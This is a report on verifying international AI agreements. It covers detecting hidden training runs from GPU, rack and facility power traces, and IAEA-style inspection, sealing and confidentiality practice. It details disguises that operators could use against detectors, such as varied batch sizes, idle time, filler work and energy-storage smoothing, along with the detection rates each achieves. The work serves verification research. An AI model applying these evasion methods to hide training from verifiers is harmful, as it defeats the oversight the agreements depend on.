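Even when the work looks like training, the alarm does not show that a model has changed. In one run, the GPU carried out the usual training steps but discarded every update, so the model did not change. The check flagged every window of that run too.

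Kimpson likens an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards. The alarm starts an investigation, and the operator may have an innocent explanation. For instance, an engineer may have installed a new version of the inference software and forgotten to tell the verifier. The inspectors could ask for the code, record the new version and check whether it produces the same pattern.

If an agreement requires operators to declare everything they run, an undeclared scientific simulation is a breach even if it is harmless. If the agreement forbids only training, an alarm set off by that simulation would take up inspectors' time without revealing a violation. A classifier could help inspectors decide which alarms to investigate first. One that Kimpson fitted for comparison raised no alarms during the same non-AI work.

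### Choosing between the two approaches

That classifier performed almost as well as the signature check at finding hidden training. It flagged all the training that ran alongside inference, but only 76% of the windows in the hardest run with altered timing. Kimpson had fitted it to examples of training, evasion and declared work from the same GPU, which is the most favourable case for a classifier. A classifier that a verifier built on its own chips might not work on the operator's.

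Kimpson fitted classifiers to Gargiulo and Kulp's published recordings and tested them on the new ones. A classifier fitted only to the ordinary recordings missed every window of one run in which training was hidden alongside inference. One also fitted to the disguised recordings detected all three such runs, but also labelled every window of declared prefill as training. A verifier could not have foreseen either problem from the published recordings.

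Some of the difference may be due to the equipment. The two studies used different sampling rates and filters, and Kimpson's version of the classifier was only 91% accurate on the original recordings, compared with the 97% that Gargiulo and Kulp reported. The comparison therefore shows that moving a classifier to a new set-up is risky, but not which approach is better.

The choice between a classifier and a signature check depends partly on how much access the verifier has. A classifier suits a verifier that cannot supervise recordings on the operator's chips, or one that only needs to detect training. A signature check suits an agreement that requires full declarations and gives inspectors regular access. Baker and colleagues propose recording declared work on the verifier's own hardware. This would make it harder for an operator to corrupt the recordings, but the patterns recorded there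 would also have to hold on the operator's chips.

The signature check could become harder to use as the declared work becomes more varied. An operator that serves dozens of models to a changing number of users would need to have all of that work recorded. Hidden training might also resemble normal work more easily if a wider range of work counts as normal. Kimpson tested only one small model and did not measure either effect.

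Both current-probe studies also had the advantage of using one probe to measure one GPU, though the probe missed the current that the GPU draws through its slot on the server's board. A meter on a rack or building would combine the signals of many GPUs, a problem that Kimpson and colleagues have so far studied only in simulation.

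## Simulated tests with a meter at the rack or facility

In October 2026, Kimpson and colleagues tested whether a meter at the racks or on the building's supply could detect a training run. They used simulated power traces because companies keep their measurements of whole data centres private.

### What reaches a distant meter

A rack or building meter might take ten readings a second, about a millionth as many as Gargiulo and Kulp's probe, so it would miss the fast variations in current that helped their classifier recognise training. Power supplies and other equipment between the chips and the meter also smooth out fast changes, but the slower changes that repeat with each training iteration can still reach the meter.

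Measuring the combined power of many GPUs can make a training run easier to detect. Suppose 1,000 GPUs behind a meter are training together and 9,000 are each serving users independently. With the simulation's values, each training GPU's power drops by about 255 watts when it communicates, so the total drops by about 255 kilowatts. Each inference GPU's power fluctuates by about 340 watts, but independent fluctuations partly cancel, leaving a total of about 32 kilowatts. If the inference GPUs instead work in groups of 256 that rise and fall together, their total fluctuation is about 500 kilowatts, roughly twice the training swing.

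Even then, the training swing repeats regularly. A power spectrum shows how much of a signal's variation occurs at each frequency. A swing that repeats every 1.1 seconds produces a narrow peak, or line, near 0.9 hertz (Hz, cycles per second), while the fluctuations from inference are spread over many frequencies.

The training line also moves, because a single overheating GPU or congested network link slows the whole run. Kimpson and colleagues cite research in which such faults cut training speed by tens of percent for tens of seconds to hours. If a run at 1.0 Hz slows by 20%, its line moves to 0.8 Hz, and a test that looks for a sharp peak at one frequency can miss it.

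### The simulated data centre

The simulated training runs follow a model that Ko and Zhu published in 2025 to study the stability of electricity grids. Power stays high for 55–80% of each iteration, then drops by about 30% while the chips communicate. Each run has a cadence between 0.5 and 1.5 Hz, and the length of each iteration varies randomly by about 10%. Kimpson and colleagues added a slower drift in the cadence.

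One large training run accounts for 90% of the site's peak AI power. Four small training runs share 5%, and four fine-tuning jobs share the remaining 5%. In the comparison case, inference replaces the large run and the eight small jobs stay the same. The detector therefore has to find the large run's line among the weaker lines that the small jobs produce in both cases.

Ko and Zhu did not model inference, so Kimpson's team built their own model of it. In their model, generating answers produces a steady load with random fluctuations between 0.1 and 4 Hz, and processing prompts adds short pulses. The size of the random fluctuations also rises and falls slowly, as it might when requests use different parts of an AI model unevenly.

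The team deliberately made inference noisy by modelling it as one huge serving system, so its fluctuations do not cancel out. The inference signal has more power than the training signal in the frequency range the detector searches, but its peaks stand out only about a tenth as much.

### Following a line that wanders

The detector uses the Viterbi algorithm, an efficient way to find the best path through a sequence of possibilities. Researchers have used it to follow changing tones in sonar recordings and in searches for gravitational waves. Here it works on a five-minute power trace:

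1. It divides the trace into 36 overlapping frames, each 16 seconds long and starting 8 seconds after the last.
2. In each frame, it measures the strength of the signal at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz, spaced 0.0625 Hz apart.
3. It divides each strength by the median for that frame and takes the natural logarithm. A typical frequency scores 0, and one that is 20 times as strong scores about 3.
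4. It chooses one frequency per frame to get the highest total score, but loses one point for every 0.0625 Hz that it moves between frames.
5. It divides the total by the number of frames and raises an alarm if the result exceeds a threshold.

This made-up example has four frames and three frequencies. The strongest frequency in each frame is in bold.

| Frame | 0.875 Hz | 0.9375 Hz | 1.0 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|
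| 1 | **3.0** | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.6 | **2.9** | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.1 | **2.7** | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.0 | 0.3 | **3.1** |

Staying at 0.9375 Hz gives 0.4 + 2.9 + 2.7 + 0.3 = 6.3 points, or about 1.6 per frame. Following the line gives 11.7 points, and subtracting 2 for the two moves leaves 9.7, or about 2.4 per frame.

With inference, the strongest frequency might be 0.5 Hz in one frame and 1.5 Hz in the next. Following that jump would incur a penalty of 16 points, far more than the peak would add. The tracker still finds a best path, but the path's score is low. In one simulated inference trace the score was 0.73, below the threshold of about 0.91.

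A full trace has about 10⁴⁹ possible paths. The tracker avoids checking them all by keeping only the best path to each frequency in each frame. In the example, the best way to reach 0.9375 Hz in the second frame is from 0.875 Hz, because 3.0 minus the one-point penalty for moving is more than the 0.4 from staying at 0.9375 Hz.

### Detection rates and the meter they need

At a false-alarm rate of 1% per five-minute window, the tracker detected every training run whose cadence typically drifted by up to 0.4 Hz. It detected 99% of those with a drift of 0.8 Hz and 96% of those with a drift of 1.5 Hz. A simpler test for a peak at a fixed frequency detected 98% of runs with no drift, but only 59% with a drift of 0.1 Hz and 23% with a drift of 0.4 Hz.

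A day has 288 five-minute windows, so a 1% false-alarm rate means about three false alarms per meter per day. The ten feeders in the earlier example of a 100,000-GPU site would produce about 29 a day, and the 3,125 rack meters about 9,000. A verifier would need to combine evidence from many windows before sending inspectors.

The tracker needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second and averages each one over no more than half a second. Detection fell to 33% with one reading a second, and to chance with one every two seconds. With one-second averaging, the tracker detected 32% of runs, even when the meter took 20 readings a second. If a server's power repeats exactly once a second, every one-second average covers one full cycle and gives the same number.

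Two readings a second are enough partly because of aliasing. At that rate, a 1.3 Hz cycle appears at 0.7 Hz, where the tracker can still find it. Some meters filter out fast changes to prevent aliasing, and one with a sharp filter would need about 3.4 readings a second to cover the whole search range.

### When the operator tries to hide the line

Kimpson and colleagues also simulated eight ways of disguising the cadence, including changing the timing of iterations and mixing the run with other jobs. The tracker detected at least 95% of windows in 43 of the 46 settings they tried. Adding random idle time hid up to 24% of windows but made the run take about 2.6 times as long.

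Only extreme variation in the amount of work per iteration hid most windows, up to 73%. This variation does not reduce the number of tokens the chips process per second, but the model learns less from them, because some updates use far more data than others and doubling the data behind an update does not make it twice as useful.

The team measured how much extra computing the strategy needs by training a small language model, with 30 million weights, on a single A100. One form of the strategy needed 267% more computing to reach the same result as ordinary training. The form that hid 73% of windows needed 93% more, or 81% after the team retuned the training settings. On the same hardware, a 30-day run would take 58 days with 93% more computing and 110 days with 267% more. The increase could be quite different for a leading model, which has thousands of times as many weights.

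Watching for longer makes hiding harder. For each window, the verifier finds the share, p, of 5,000 simulated windows without the large run that score at least as high. It then multiplies a running total, which starts at 1, by:

1 ÷ (2 × √p)

A window multiplies the total by 5 if only 1% of the comparison windows match its score, and by about 0.7 if its score is typical. The verifier raises an alarm when the total passes 1,000, so five 1% windows in a row would trigger one. The target false-alarm rate is 0.1% for the whole monitoring period, however long it lasts. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, the verifier raised three false alarms.

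The rule caught 87% of runs with the most effective disguise within a day, and every run with the other form of work variation within six hours. More time would not catch all the remaining runs with the most effective disguise, because in 25 of the 200 the total did not grow on average. A more thorough method, which adds up evidence from every possible path, raised detection of individual windows with this disguise only from 28% to 36%.

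### Which results depend on assumptions

| Result | Basis |
|---|---|
| At least 96% of openly run training detected | Ko and Zhu's training model, based on published measurements; assumed drift; an inference model that nobody has checked against real traces |
| False-alarm rates of 1% per window and 0.1% per run | The same inference model and the assumed mix of small jobs |
| At least two readings a second, averaged over no more than half a second | Assumed cadence of 0.5–1.5 Hz; no sharp filter in the meter |
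| Up to 73% of windows hidden, and at least 87% of those runs caught within a day | The simulated site and the strategies tried |
| 93–267% more computing needed | Measured on one small model |

The false-alarm rates are especially uncertain because the team set the alarm thresholds using their own simulated inference, and real inference could be more regular. They suggest that a verifier set its threshold using recordings from the monitored site that are known to contain no training, but the verifier would then face the earlier problem of obtaining genuine reference recordings.

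The assumed run also accounts for most of the site's load, whereas an operator might hide a smaller run among a lot of inference. The tracker did detect runs with as little as 20% of the peak power, but the rest of the simulated power went to other training and fine-tuning jobs, which produce lines of their own. In a separate test without those jobs, three classifiers detected every run that made up half the load alongside unrelated work. Neither test shows how small a run the tracker could find among inference alone.

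### What engineers have measured

Engineers have observed the same kind of power swings in real data centres. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025) presents readings from a large training job on H100 servers at Microsoft, in which the variation was concentrated between 0.2 and 3 Hz. The paper reports that swings can reach tens of megawatts in a single data centre, and that a GPU's power can fall almost to its idle level while it communicates. This drop is much deeper than the 30% in the simulation, so the line in a real data centre's power readings could be stronger.

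The simulation's contrast between training and inference also has some support from industry. According to Uptime Intelligence's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026), training causes large steps in power every few seconds, while inference does not create similar patterns.

The tracker could miss a run with five-second iterations, because its cadence of 0.2 Hz is below the range the tracker searches. Choukse and colleagues report that power can drop anywhere from about once a second to once every tens of seconds, depending on the size of the job. Sharp drops also produce weaker lines at multiples of the cadence, in this case 0.4 and 0.6 Hz, for example, which the tracker might find. But the simulation included no large run with a cadence below 0.35 Hz. The verifier could extend the search to lower frequencies by using frames longer than 16 seconds.

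Whether existing meters could record the cadence depends on the type:

- Rack meters may be far too slow as data centres normally use them. Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, measured a server with eight H100s through its rack's power unit and management software. They recorded its power once a minute, which was enough to find a median of 7.9 kilowatts while it trained a language model, but not to see individual iterations.
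- The control systems that electricity companies use to supervise the grid typically update every one to five seconds, according to Chatterjee, Follum and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations*. This is also too slow.
- Phasor measurement units, which many grid companies already use, report voltage and current 30 to 120 times a second. In a test by Chatterjee and colleagues, a simulated unit measured a 1 Hz oscillation almost as accurately as a recording of the full electrical waveform did.
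- Waveform recorders take thousands of samples a second and capture much faster oscillations, but they produce so much data that grid companies usually record only disturbances.

Phasor units are less reliable for faster oscillations. In October 2024, one in Texas recorded a cryptocurrency mine's power oscillating by 25 megawatts at 7.5 Hz, while a faster recorder at the same place showed 50 megawatts at 23 Hz. This weakness matters more for protecting the grid than for following a training cadence near 1 Hz. A phasor unit at the grid connection also has the advantage of belonging to someone other than the data centre's operator, although it measures the power of the whole site.

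### Smoothing power to protect the grid

Grid companies want to reduce the power swings that the tracker is meant to detect. Long transmission lines and the turbine shafts in power stations have natural frequencies at which they oscillate easily, and a data centre whose power draw keeps swinging at one of those frequencies could cause damage. Chatterjee and colleagues list several limits that North American grid companies have proposed.

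If a site's training load of 90 megawatts dropped by 30% in each iteration, its power would swing by 27 megawatts. To meet American Transmission Company's limit of 25 megawatts for repeated oscillations, the operator would have to remove only about 7% of the swing. A limit proposed in Texas, 10 megawatts within five seconds, would require removing 63%. Alberta's proposed limit of 16 kilowatts in any tenth of a second allows a change of only 80 kilowatts in half a second. At one iteration per second, meeting it would require removing more than 99% of the swing.

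Operators can smooth the load in three main ways. One is to give the GPUs filler work, calculations that only keep the power up while the chips communicate. Choukse and colleagues' system, Firefly, does this and can raise a GPU's power to its rated maximum. The filler work wastes energy and takes some computing capacity from the training. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) reports that similar software, which users can turn on with a single setting, completely removed the training pulses on a large training cluster.

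GPU firmware can partly smooth a chip's power draw. NVIDIA says its GB200 chips have adjustable limits on how fast power can rise or fall, as well as a minimum power level. *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (2026) also describes a "power burner" mode that keeps a chip's power from falling too quickly when a job ends.

The third option is to store energy in batteries or capacitors, which charge when the chips need less power and discharge when they need more. *EasyRider* (2026) proposes a rack power supply that spreads millisecond changes in power over 30 seconds or more, without changing the software or the GPUs. Larger batteries could serve a whole site, but *Communication Delay Robust Control of BESS for AI Training Load Smoothing* (2026) calls it an open challenge to control them well enough to smooth these fast swings.

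### What smoothing would do to detection

None of these smoothing projects tested whether a meter could still detect training. Kimpson and colleagues simulated partial smoothing, but not energy storage large enough to flatten the load.

In their simulation, removing half the power swing near the training cadence reduced detection by no more than two percentage points. Removing 90–100% of the swing at 1.0–1.2 Hz cut detection to 45–63%. Some real systems could have a similar effect. For example, *Grid-Mode-Aware AI Data Center Power Smoothing via Bayesian-Optimized Hybrid Energy Storage System* (2026) proposes using batteries and capacitors to smooth power swings at the frequencies most harmful to the grid, which could include the training cadence.

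Smoothing that reduces all frequencies equally should affect the tracker less, because the tracker compares each frequency with the others in the same frame. The comparison works until the signal is as weak as the meter's own noise. In the simulation, the training run's background fluctuations would become that weak if smoothing made them about 30 times smaller. The example site would have to make its swing more than 300 times smaller to meet Alberta's limit, so a verifier there would probably need a much more precise meter than the simulated one.

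One of the eight disguises raised the power during the communication phase, as filler work does. The tracker detected every run at every setting. This seems to conflict with the report from the large cluster that filler work removed the pulses completely, but the simulation may not be a fair test of a smoothed site, because it flattened only the large run and left the eight small jobs unchanged. With the large load flat, the tracker may have found the small jobs' lines, which noisy inference would otherwise have hidden.

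If storage hides the cadence, the verifier could place its meter between the storage and the chips, or measure the power flowing in and out of the storage, which has to charge and discharge in time with the training. Both options work well for a battery that serves the whole building. If every rack has its own storage, as with EasyRider, the verifier would have to put meters inside the racks.

Neither option would help against filler work, which flattens the power at the chip. A verifier with a current probe might still be able to distinguish filler from real training by faster variations in the current, but nobody has tested this. A flat load alone would not be grounds for suspicion, since the operator may be smoothing it to meet the grid company's rules.

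### Other loads with a similar rhythm

A line in the power spectrum shows that something is repeating, which need not be training. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five such loads:

- a program that performs every training step but discards each update
- a program that computes gradients and never updates the model
- a repetitive calculation unrelated to AI
- a power controller that oscillates
- inference with requests that arrive in regular waves

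Three classifiers could perfectly distinguish ordinary training from the simulated inference, but all three labelled at least 97% of the traces from each of these loads as training. If two loads draw power in the same pattern, more sensitive analysis of the same meter readings cannot tell them apart.

Some of these patterns occur in ordinary operation. On a real A100, the card's own power management produced a cycle at 0.31–0.45 Hz whenever the load varied. The cycle should matter less at a large site, because the cards' controllers are not synchronised and their swings would partly cancel.

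Permitted inference is a more serious source of false alarms. Busy servers that only process prompts can repeat the same steps in unison, and so can a large batch of evaluations run overnight. These cases could be exceptions to Uptime Intelligence's statement that inference does not produce such patterns. Permitted fine-tuning produces its own line, which does not show whether the job is small enough to be allowed.

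Gravitational-wave researchers deal with a similar problem by keeping a list of frequencies that their own equipment produces. A verifier could make such a list for each data centre, but would need access to study the hardware. An operator that knew the list could adjust its training to match one of the listed frequencies.

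## What existing monitoring schemes show about installation and inspection

Inspectors would have to work inside the operator's building to list the frequencies that a data centre's own hardware produces. Nuclear inspectors have worked inside operators' plants for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, leaves instruments running in these plants for months at a time.

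The IAEA's 2011 handbook *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* describes a monitor for research reactors that is similar to a data-centre power meter. The monitor measures the temperature and flow of the cooling water to calculate how much energy the reactor has produced, and inspectors compare the result with the power level the operator declared. A large excess could mean that the reactor has made material for a weapon.

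The same measurement could work on liquid-cooled AI servers:

heat in kilowatts ≈ 4.2 × flow in litres per second × temperature rise in °C

Water flowing through a rack at one litre a second and warming by 10°C carries away about 42 kilowatts of heat. Measuring the flow and temperature rise would give inspectors a rack-by-rack version of the heat check described earlier, although it would miss hidden chips with separate cooling.

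### Leaving instruments in someone else's plant

A typical unattended monitoring system consists of sensors and a cabinet designed to reveal tampering. The cabinet holds a computer, the electronics that read the sensors and a backup power supply. Before installing a system, the IAEA runs it at headquarters on simulated signals for at least 90 days, about as long as it will run between inspectors' visits. The IAEA installs the system only if it completes the test without a failure.

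An installed system with a remote connection sends headquarters its measurements and "state of health" data, such as battery level and signs of tampering. Technicians normally check the state-of-health data every day, and within three working days at most. Inspectors may not review the measurements for weeks. A similar delay would be acceptable for a training run that lasts months, but a short run could finish before anyone looked at the log.

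The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) puts the availability of the agency's digital cameras, measuring instruments, unattended systems and electronic seals above 99.9%, and attributes this to duplicate parts and preventive maintenance. The figure counts failures per use, so a verifier could not convert it directly into an allowance for missing hours in a log. But it suggests that monitoring devices in a data centre need not fail often, and that frequent fault reports from an operator would justify a visit.

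Many of the IAEA's devices and containers also carry seals. One electronic seal in the handbook sends a pulse of light around a loop of optical fibre about eight times a second and records when anyone opens the loop. If someone opens its housing, the seal erases the cryptographic keys it uses to prove its identity. A separate battery, which lasts about ten years, reserves enough power to do this.

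Seals provide evidence of entry but do not prevent it. Even that evidence is reliable only if inspectors also examine the container and the wire, because an intruder could cut through the back of a cabinet and leave the seal on its door intact. An independent body checks every type of seal and unattended system for weaknesses before the IAEA relies on it.

### Sharing equipment with the operator

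Using a baseboard management controller or network card as a sensor would mean relying on equipment that the operator also needs. The IAEA sometimes does this to save money and avoid installing two sets of instruments. Tolk and Zendel (2009), in *Considerations for Joint Use of Equipment*, set out its conditions:

- The head of the IAEA's safeguards department must approve each arrangement.
- Specialists must look for weaknesses in the equipment as the two parties will actually use it, even if it has already passed a general assessment.
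- The equipment stays under seal, and the operator cannot get at it unless the IAEA is present.
- The IAEA approves and installs every upgrade and software patch.
- The operator may have to wait for the readings, and may never see some of them.

A data-centre operator could hardly accept these conditions for a whole management controller, because its staff use it to restart servers and fix faults. The conditions would be easier to accept for a small logging unit that the operator never needs to touch, which is a reason to separate the log from the rest of the controller.

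Tolk and Zendel also warn that adding authentication to a finished design has proved expensive and may be impossible. World Nuclear News' *Viewpoint* recommends planning for safeguards early in a nuclear facility's design, partly to avoid costly retrofits. A verifier may therefore get better results from the next generation of servers than from altering the current one, but would have to wait for it.

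Borrowed equipment can also have the wrong kind of protection. A critique published by the Acronym Institute describes two seals that the United States developed for domestic use and the IAEA later adopted. Staff at American national laboratories said the seals had been modified first, but the critics examined them and found only very minor changes. People who use seals for domestic security can assume that the site's owner is on their side, but treaty inspectors cannot. Manufacturers likewise design management controllers mainly to keep outsiders out.

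The IAEA plans for a much stronger opponent. Tolk and Zendel assume that a state knows everything about the equipment except its passwords and secret keys, can probably get a copy to practise on, and can make exact counterfeits of a damaged enclosure. Practising would be even easier with commercial servers, because a state could buy as many as it liked.

Equipment that does not meet the IAEA's conditions can still be useful. The agency may compare an operator's readings with its trusted measurements, without relying on the operator's readings alone. Readings from today's management controllers could be compared with those from an independent power meter in the same way. If the two disagreed, inspectors would know where to investigate first.

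### Why inspectors hold readings back

Operators worry about what a monitor reveals to outsiders, and the IAEA also tries to limit what it reveals to operators. The IAEA prefers not to share a measurement until the operator has made its declaration, because an operator that knows an instrument's readings and accuracy can adjust its declarations to stay within the measurement error and divert a little nuclear material each time.

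A data centre operator would have the same opportunity if it learned of a shared error in its power meters, because it could use the unrecorded power for hidden work. The verifier could prevent this by requiring the operator to commit to its declaration before seeing the readings. But this conflicts with the operator's need to check everything the verifier's equipment sends out. Encrypting the readings and giving the operator the key later might meet both needs, although the operator would have to wait to confirm what had left the building.

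### When an instrument reports something odd

The IAEA's access depends on safeguards agreements, which were in force with 191 states in June 2025. *Containment and Surveillance* (2021) cites one such agreement that lets the agency install its own cameras and seals if the detailed arrangements with the state provide for them. An AI agreement would need similar terms for meters, because negotiating every installation would give the operator time to prepare.

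It would also need a procedure for alarms. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft open to correction by experts, proposes that the two sides agree in advance on a series of steps. At each step the operator discloses more, until the investigation can attribute the anomaly to a fault or to cheating. The procedure is meant to keep the operator from blaming every anomaly on a malfunction, which would leave the monitor with no deterrent effect, without letting the verifier treat every bug as a violation, which would soon end the agreement. Engineers would need to test the system beforehand to learn which false alarms it typically produces.

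The operator may also refuse to let inspectors in. Baker and colleagues suggest treating a refusal to cooperate as a presumed violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation. That would settle how to interpret the refusal but would not restore access. Inspections in Iran stopped after attacks on its nuclear sites in June 2025, according to a statement by the head of the IAEA (2025). A board document from the IAEA (2026) expresses grave concern that inspectors had been unable to verify Iran's previously declared enriched uranium for nearly a year.

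Instruments can fill some gaps in inspectors' access if the state still wants the equipment to work. During the war in Ukraine, remote equipment has helped the IAEA keep track of nuclear material at sites that were hard for inspectors to reach.

A year's gap in monitoring would, in one respect, do more harm to an AI agreement than to a nuclear one. Inspectors who return to a nuclear site can weigh and measure the uranium that is still there. But if a data centre's logs for a month are missing, nobody can find out from the chips afterwards what they computed that month, and the operator can copy any model it trained onto a drive and take it off site.

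### Too many devices, replaced too often

The IAEA monitors far fewer objects than a chip-level scheme would. A slide from a 2021 American Nuclear Society meeting lists 1,563 IAEA surveillance cameras and 24,800 seals at nuclear facilities worldwide. An IAEA bulletin reports only about 400 radiation and other sensors, the nearest equivalent to power meters.

| Where the monitors go at a site with 100,000 GPUs | Devices | Compared with the IAEA's 24,800 seals worldwide |
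|---|---|---|
| Every chip | 100,000 | Four times as many |
| Every server | 12,500 | Half as many |
| Every rack | 3,125 | An eighth as many |
| Every building feeder | 10 | Far fewer |

Inspecting the devices would be a large job too. The IAEA has a core group of about 275 inspectors, who verified about 27,900 seals in 2021, or roughly 100 each, alongside their other work. At that rate, checking a seal on every server at a single site once a year would take more than 120 inspectors.

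Random sampling would reduce the work. If the operator had opened 1% of the 12,500 seals, checking 300 at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one opened seal. If it had opened only 13, the chance would be about 27%, but 13 servers contain 104 GPUs, too few for the large-scale activity that Baker and colleagues want to detect. Tampering with a single meter on a building feeder could hide thousands of GPUs, so sampling works much less well for these meters and the verifier should check every one.

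A harder problem is that AI hardware is replaced faster than the IAEA's seals. The IAEA's metal cap seal had been in service for more than 30 years by 2011. Its first electronic seal dates from the late 1970s, and that seal's successor is only now being replaced by a third design, which had reached eight facilities in four states by mid-2025. NVIDIA announced the A100 in 2020, the H100 in 2022 and the B200 in 2024. A probe that fits one server board may not fit the next, and each new version of the probe would need its own tests.

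Rack and feeder meters should last longer because they depend on the building's electrical connections rather than the chip's design, though new chips would still need new reference recordings.

Installation can be slow even when the host is willing. In Canada, the IAEA is improving its monitoring of power reactors and the stores for their used fuel. In the year to June 2025, it finished installing cameras at one site and settled the equipment specifications for one of three dry stores. Talks about the other facilities, including who would pay, were continuing. Cankaya wants an AI verification system to be ready within weeks or months. Meeting that schedule would require standard parts and agreed access from the start.

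### What data centres already report

Existing reporting schemes show that companies can supply data about their computing sites without much disruption. But these schemes were set up to manage energy use and maintain hardware, and they provide little protection against a dishonest operator.

The European Union's Energy Efficiency Directive requires operators of most data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report information such as energy use every year. Sites that serve only defence or civil protection are exempt, as is information that the law protects as a trade secret.

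A yearly electricity total could help confirm how much hardware a site has, but it would reveal little about how the operator used it. A site that draws a steady 100 megawatts uses 876 gigawatt-hours a year. A hidden job on 5,000 GPUs for 30 days would use about 3.6 gigawatt-hours, or 0.4% of the total. If the job replaced declared work that used as much power, the total would not change.

The United States is at an earlier stage. In March 2026 the Energy Information Administration, the federal agency for energy statistics, began pilot surveys in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC. The agency identified 196 companies and planned to ask each about the energy sources, electricity use and other details of at least one data centre (EIA 2026). A company with several sites in a region could therefore leave some out.

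Answers to the EIA's pilot surveys are voluntary, and the agency's administrator wrote in a letter that they will not count as official statistics. The EIA will use them to improve its questions for a mandatory national survey. It planned to finish the pilots by 30 September 2026, according to Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026). A mandatory survey would cover more sites, but its answers could not reveal hidden work unless someone checked them against a meter.

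Chip makers' software provides much more frequent data. In December 2025, NVIDIA announced a service that collects readings such as power use, utilisation and errors from a customer's GPUs and displays them on a dashboard. NVIDIA also said its software could estimate a chip's location from the time messages take to reach the company's servers. Customers choose whether to install the monitoring program. A willing operator could conveniently share telemetry through the service, but the readings are still self-reports, and the verifier would also have to trust NVIDIA.

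### Paying for the meters and fitting them

Cankaya expects that companies and governments will accept monitoring only if it costs less than 10% of the price of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. For 100,000 GPUs at $30,000 each, 1% is $30 million, which could pay for $300 of equipment per GPU, $2,400 per server or $9,600 per rack. Putting a probe on every GPU would leave little money for sealed enclosures, whereas rack meters could be much more elaborate.

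Over time, people may cost more than the instruments. Cankaya does not expect seals alone to stop a state in the near future, and assumes continuous physical monitoring with cameras, sensors or vetted guards. The verifier would know who entered the data centre and which devices they touched. This would be quite intrusive at a site where technicians replace failed parts every day.

Downtime should be a smaller expense. If fitting a probe took a server out of service for two hours, the operator would lose 200,000 GPU-hours across 12,500 servers, about 0.02% of what the site can supply in a year. But ten teams that each fitted four servers a day would need 313 working days. The operator could reduce the disruption by fitting probes during scheduled maintenance. At a site where each rack has two power supplies, technicians might be able to fit a meter to one while the other kept the servers running.

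Operators may accept these costs if they get something in return. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to more than a dozen countries, which blocks harmless uses as well as military ones. If a verifier could check how a buyer used the chips, the government might be able to allow more sales.

### Trade secrets in a power trace

A power trace contains no text, code or model weights, but it can reveal the structure of the neural network a GPU is running. Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Can One Hear the Shape of a Neural Network?*, worked out this structure from the signal of a cheap magnetic sensor placed on the GPU's power cable. The verifier's probe for measuring electrical current would sit in the same place.

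Slower meters reveal less about a model but still expose business information. Ten readings a second from a rack or feeder could show when a company started a large training run, how often the run crashed and when it ended. The size of the power swing could indicate how many chips the run used. With the values in Kimpson and colleagues' simulation, a repeated drop of 255 kilowatts would suggest about 1,000 GPUs. A competitor could use this to guess when a new model would appear.

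The simplest protection is to record no more than the check requires. A verifier only confirming that chips are off does not need thousands of readings a second. A filter in the meter could remove fast changes from the readings before anyone stored them, although this would also rule out some of the methods that worked best in the laboratory. Where a check requires more detailed traces, the operator could use the commitments described earlier.

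Another option is to analyse the readings inside the sealed device and release only the result. The IAEA's handbook describes a similar instrument, used at some uranium enrichment plants, that measures the gas in the pipes and tells inspectors only "yes" or "no" on whether the plant is producing highly enriched uranium, which weapons need. A data-centre monitor could likewise report "nothing unusual" without revealing the readings.

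A yes-or-no result would make mistakes in the monitor harder to find. The silent failures in Kimpson's tests would have given the same result as a working monitor at an honest site. Besides running the realistic tests Kimpson recommends, the verifier might need to examine a few full traces in a secure facility.

Under its rules, the IAEA encrypts the data it transmits from a site and treats the contents as confidential, and states have a right to know what kind of information it sends. These rules protect against outsiders and careless staff, but they would do less to reassure a company that suspects the verifier itself of spying for a rival.

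### Keeping a monitor from becoming a means of control

Baker and colleagues warn that verification could expose sensitive information, slow innovation and concentrate information and power in the hands of whoever runs it. A government could use an AI agreement to justify installing meters, then use the readings to watch companies or research groups unrelated to the agreement.

The proposed safeguards would limit monitoring to large-scale computing. All parties would thoroughly vet the sensors and network taps and restrict what these devices can do, and technology that protects confidentiality would limit what the verifier learns. If a verification device can also enforce rules, more than one party would have to approve any use of that power.

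The last safeguard matters most for management controllers and interlocks, which could stop the operator's work as well as record it. A verifier that only needs evidence has good reason to choose equipment that cannot stop the work, such as a current probe.

The limit on scale is harder to build into a device. A feeder meter records everything in the building, including work for small customers who fall outside the agreement. The verifier could agree to look only for large, sustained jobs, but someone could still misuse the rest of the data. Deleting traces after a fixed period would reduce this risk, but it would also prevent the verifier from rechecking them after discovering a new way of hiding training.

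Cankaya also suggests that the operator could insist that each inspection team include people from different backgrounds who watch one another, so that a single government could not easily use an inspection to steal secrets.

### Starting where there is less to hide

In July 2025, Baker and colleagues listed pilot programmes among the work still to be done and suggested that companies could volunteer for trials or work with government AI safety institutes. Cankaya's draft design still needs criticism on paper before anyone tries to defeat it in a laboratory. The European reporting duty, the American survey and NVIDIA's monitoring service all collect relevant data, but none tests whether power meters, management controllers or network cards can be used to check declared AI work.

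A pilot could begin at publicly funded computing centres. AI companies have commercial reasons to keep data from their large training runs private, and independent researchers rarely have access to thousands of chips. A public centre that trains an open model has enough chips for such runs and is free to publish the data. Switzerland's Alps system, for example, has more than 10,000 NVIDIA GH200 chips, and its users trained Apertus, a model whose weights and training data are public.

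The work could proceed in stages:

1. The centre publishes the telemetry that its GPUs already produce, with labels showing when they were training a model, running one or doing unrelated work.
2. Other public centres do the same, so that the collection covers different chips, software and cooling systems.
3. The centres add independent power meters and network taps, and researchers compare them with the GPUs' own readings.
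4. Researchers add attestation and other protections, then invite outsiders to try to fool the system.

The early stages would provide the long recordings of normal operation that the laboratory tests and simulations lacked. A few months of labelled readings from a large public system could show how often the proposed detectors raise false alarms on real workloads, and whether a distant meter can distinguish training from busy inference.

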